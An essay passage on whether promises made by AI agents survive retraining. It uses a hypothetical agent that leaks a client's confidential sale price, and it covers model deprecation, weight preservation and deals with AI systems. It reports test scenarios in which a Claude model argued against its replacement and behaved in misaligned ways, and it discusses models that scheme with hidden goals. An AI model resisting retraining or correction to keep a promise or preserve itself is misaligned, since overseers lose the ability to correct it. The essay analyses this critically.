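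The test scores also measure likeness, whereas Parfit's connections are causal. Ana remembers promising because she promised. A model trained from scratch might give nearly the same answers as the March version without inheriting anything from it, just as a stranger might happen to share Ana's opinions. Ben's June assistant does descend from the March one, because the company started from the March weights. To measure connectedness in Parfit's sense, a researcher would need the company's training records as well as the test scores.

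## Which of the human answers carry over to retrained AI systems

Leila owns a chain of bakeries and is preparing to sell it. She uses an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks with little supervision, to organise her papers and answer buyers' questions. In January she uploads a document stating the lowest price she would accept, and the agent promises to keep it confidential for two years. In July the developer trains the model further to make it more forthcoming. In October a buyer asks what Leila would settle for, and the agent gives him the figure.

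Nobody chose Ana's new outlook for her, but the developer planned and carried out the change that exposed Leila's secret. Many of the answers that fit Ana therefore depend, in Leila's case, on whether the developer or some part of the AI system, such as the conversation thread, made the promise.

### Whether retraining weakens the promise

Parfit's scaling argument fails if the developer made the promise to Leila, because only the developer's product has changed.

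If the conversation thread is the promisor, the argument carries over with changes. The developer can test both versions of the agent, as the company behind Ben's assistant could. Suppose the July version is 60 per cent as ready to keep secrets as the January version. A proportional rule would cut the weight of the promise from 100 to 60. This would partly excuse the agent for disclosing Leila's price because it had become more likely to do so.

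Retraining can also be fast and reversible. A developer that kept the January weights could restore them in an afternoon. The strength of the promise would then fall to 60 in July and return to 100 when the old weights were restored, although nothing had happened between Leila and the agent. Palmer, who asked what it could mean to owe someone part of a secret, would have good reason to reject that result. The developer has less of an excuse than Ana, because it can undo its change and she could not simply go back to believing.

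### Why anyone owes Leila secrecy

| Theory | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Carries over with changes | Lost trust costs the developer customers and costs the agent nothing, so a fair practice would make the developer answer for the promise |
| Assurance | Carries over with changes | Leila relied on the assurance as Ben did, but the developer has to be the one who gave it |
| Normative power | Fails for the agent, carries over for the developer | Companies can already bind themselves, and nobody has shown that the agent can |
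| Joint commitment | Carries over with changes | The January thread may count as a party, but a new chat has never expressed readiness to Leila |
| Resolve | Fails | The retraining removed the firm disposition that the promise expressed |

The assurance account gives Leila the strongest claim. Scanlon's conditions require the promisor to intend to assure the promisee, and the developer meets them if it advertises the agent as discreet. A plain warning that the agent's assurances might not outlast an update would have weakened her claim.

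The normative-power view might one day cover an AI system. As Bagchi describes it, the idea behind the view is that people construct their own agency by treating their promises as binding. That could apply to a system with lasting projects of its own, but Leila's agent has only the tasks she sets it.

### What holds the promisor together

Korsgaard's argument from having a single body fails for the agent, because nothing stops copies of it from giving two buyers opposite answers at the same moment. Her distinction between changes that people author and changes that others impose carries over. By that distinction, the retrained agent is like the Ana whom captors brainwashed. That comparison doesn't help the developer, which is in the captors' position.

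Sometimes the promisee makes the change, since some developers let business customers train a model further on their own data. If Leila had done this to make the agent chattier with buyers, she could hardly complain about the result, just as Ben could hardly complain if he had brainwashed his sister out of her faith.

For Hinchman, a later self looks back and judges a commitment, but a developer can also shape that later self. If the developer trained a 2028 version to approve of the disclosure, its approval would count for as little as Ana's thanks to a trustee who had drugged her.

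Ben could recognise his sister, but Leila can't tell that anything has changed, because she sees the same name and logo in October as in January. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public record for robots that keep learning. The operator writes down what a robot is for, what it may not do and what authority it has, then publishes a code computed from that document. Changing any word of the document changes the code. The robot's identity is tied to this published commitment, not to its weights, and a separate program checks every action against the commitment. The robot can learn freely within its limits, but only the operator can widen them, which requires a signature and changes the public code.

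If a rule against disclosing Leila's document were part of such a commitment, retraining the model would not remove it. This may be safer than relying on the model, since in the experiments that Qin and colleagues summarise, teaching a model an operator's specific rule produced only general caution. They warn that they built the example system themselves, and that their guarantee holds only if the checking program correctly identifies what each action does. That is difficult with secrets, because a buyer can learn a price from a hint.

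Molina compared a promise to a lock whose only key belongs to the promisee. Here, though, the developer could sign away Leila's protection without her consent, and the record would only show that it had done so. Requiring her signature as well would fix this.

### Whether an earlier instruction should prevail

Suppose the agent saved a note in January telling it to ignore any later conclusion that disclosure would be acceptable, and a buyer now spends an hour arguing that Leila secretly wants him to know the price. Franklin-Hall's criterion, which looks to the values that remain at the later time, carries over well here because the agent's trained values have not changed, and the note expresses them better than a reply the buyer extracted by pressure. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, Anthropic similarly argues for firm rules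 where their absence would invite manipulation, though it generally prefers good judgement to rules.

Franklin-Hall's criterion does not support the note after retraining, because the values behind the note are gone, as Ana's were when her trustee kept paying. The developer installed both the January values and the ones that replaced them, so the objection that installed values do not belong to the agent applies equally to both. In any case, the criterion is about a person's authority over herself, and Leila's claim does not depend on what the agent values.

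### What the law would say

The answer on legal release carries over easily, because Leila's contract is with the developer. Matsumura writes that contract law "is not sympathetic to regret", and a developer that regretted its promise would fare no better than Ana. It could not plead changed circumstances, since it made the change itself. No payment can make a buyer forget a price, so a court order before the leak would help Leila more than damages afterwards.

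The rules that protect people from having to keep working for a cause or an employer do not carry over, because they protect a person's control over her own life and the developer has nothing comparable at stake. If the agent's assurances do not bind the developer under the contract, Leila may have to rely on what the developer told her elsewhere.

### Whether the promise was sincere

Ana could sincerely promise to pay whether or not she kept her faith, because the payments were up to her. But the developer determines whether the agent will still keep secrets after July, and the January model may contain no information about the developer's plans. By Marsili's definition, the agent was probably not lying, since it had no belief that it would fail to keep its promise.

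The developer is better placed to forecast changes to the system. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 1 September 2027 as the earliest date on which the company might retire Claude Fable 5.1, which was released on 1 September 2026. A two-year promise made on the day of release would run a year past the earliest retirement date. A developer that lets an agent make such promises without arranging for them to be kept after a change is at least reckless.

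### Promises that get in the way of correction

If Ana had altered her own character to escape her debt, she would have broken a duty not to sabotage her promise. The same duty would be dangerous in an AI agent, because if the January version treated any change that might lead to disclosure as sabotage, its promise to Leila would give it a reason to hinder retraining, even when the developer was correcting a serious fault.

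Tests have already produced resistance of this kind. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 faced replacement and argued for its continued existence, especially if the new model did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it no other option, it engaged in what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". A promise to a client would give a model an additional, respectable reason to behave this way.

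According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's constitution instructs Claude to be broadly safe before anything else, so that humans can oversee AI during this stage of its development. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* gives the wording as "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI". The word "appropriate" presumably excludes someone who steals the weights and retrains them. Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude but expects to revise it, so a promise Claude makes under one version may come due under another.

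Leila's promise could have had any of three wordings:

| Wording | Reason for the agent to resist retraining? | What Leila is owed after July |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent will keep your document secret, whatever happens." | Yes | Secrecy, from an agent that the developer has altered |
| "The agent will keep it secret unless the developer changes the agent." | No | Nothing, since any update ends the promise |
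| "The developer may change the agent at any time, and will itself keep your document secret." | No | Secrecy for the remaining eighteen months |

The wording that binds the developer is the best of these. Developers need to be free to change the agent, but not to cancel what they owe Leila. The developer could keep the promise by testing the new version with questions like the buyer's before releasing it, storing the document where the agent can't reach it, or restoring the old version if the tests went badly. If it had to fix a dangerous fault overnight and couldn't test for leaks, the emergency might override the promise for a time, but the developer would still owe Leila a warning and compensation for any loss. She should also know from the start that the developer's staff may read the agent's records, because a promise that shut them out would hamper oversight too.

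*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* suggests that Anthropic commit to asking both its employee Amanda Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about any change to the constitution, and to saying so publicly if it overrides either of them. This would give the model a say without a veto. Anthropic could still retrain its models as it saw fit, but outsiders would know when it had done so against advice.

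### Promises made to AI systems

Developers have also made promises to their models, which they can later retrain. In Parfit's story, the Russian's wife doubted that her changed husband could release her from her promise. If she had drugged him until he stopped caring about the peasants and then asked him to release her, nobody would accept the release. A developer would do much the same if it promised to preserve a model and then trained it to agree to its own deletion.

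In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models when it retires them and record their preferences, but it did not promise to act on them. Its reasons were the safety risk from models that try to avoid shutdown, some users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, and the possibility that models have welfare. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

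Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model remains available to paying users. Anthropic also gave it a newsletter for weekly essays because it had expressed interest in sharing its reflections. The company has not committed to doing the same for other models, and it concedes that interview answers can depend on the context and on the model's trust in the company. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* complains that the line between philosophical caution and marketing is getting blurrier.

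Preserving the weights matters more here than the newsletter because it preserves the promisee. If a later model waives a claim, someone can still ask the earlier model whether it would too. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to their retirement and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic, by its own account, addresses shutdown-avoidance partly by training models to view such events more positively. On either explanation, a newer model's calm is poor evidence that an older one would have waived its claim.

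A company can also drop a promise when it changes its mind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new, more flexible policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The promise to keep old weights is easier to believe because keeping them costs much less than pausing.

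### Deals and their credibility

Some researchers want to offer deals to AI systems that may be pursuing hidden goals, for example by paying a model to reveal the security flaws it has found. The model would need a reason to believe the offer. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* points out that AI systems are not legal persons and can't rely on courts to enforce a contract, and suggests that a foundation hold the money, with trustees who represent the model's interests. This arrangement resembles Kading's idea of transferring the power of release to a third party, and it would make it harder for the developer to avoid payment by retraining the model. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds that developers should not deceive models about deals, and should keep weights and records so they can later work out fair compensation.

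Because a model's values can change, it is doubtful that the model would keep its side of a long deal. In the discussion under Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025), a reader observed that a promise to be safe and useful from 2026 to 2028 seems to require an agent whose identity and intentions persist for years. Nardo agreed that present systems are nothing like that. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, it is also unclear whether a deal with one chat would bind any of the others. Redwood Research prefers to solve this by training the model on documents about the deal, so that every copy acts on it. Retraining could therefore help a model keep a promise, even though it broke the promise to Leila.

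These difficulties shrink when both sides can check the results soon. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, with up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time. Offering money made no more difference than offering to take the objection directly to Fish, so the experiment is little evidence of whether the model valued payment. But the researchers paid the $4,000 as offered, which gives later models some reason to believe similar offers.

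### Agreements worth making only before a change

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some agreements are possible only early, so parties that wait for their values to settle before making large commitments may miss them. Similarly, nobody can insure a house against a lightning strike that has already happened. Suppose that the United States and China each have an even chance of using advanced AI to gain control of most future resources. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each cares about the order of magnitude of its share, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1). Both should therefore prefer an agreement that gives them 5,000 each, but once one side has won, it has no reason to share.

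The same reasoning extends to moral questions. Two people might bet on whether long reflection, aided by AI, will lead people to conclude that there are moral facts or that there are none. The loser could not ask for release merely because her views had changed, since both had agreed to bet on what people would come to think.

Forethought accepts that people may also later realise that such a deal was foolish from the start, however it turned out. It therefore suggests that the parties let an agreed arbiter void badly conceived deals, that society cap what anyone can stake, perhaps at 10 per cent of their future resources, and that large agreements run for a fixed term before renegotiation. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty, for example, provided for a review after thirty years. Ana's promise to Ben had none of these safeguards, and she would have benefited from a review at 50.

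Insurance works badly, however, when one party controls the insured event. If a developer agreed to pay a model only if a later version still held certain values, the developer could train those values out of the later version and owe nothing. A fair agreement would need a third party to hold the money and to decide, with access to the earlier weights, whether the developer had made the change to avoid paying.
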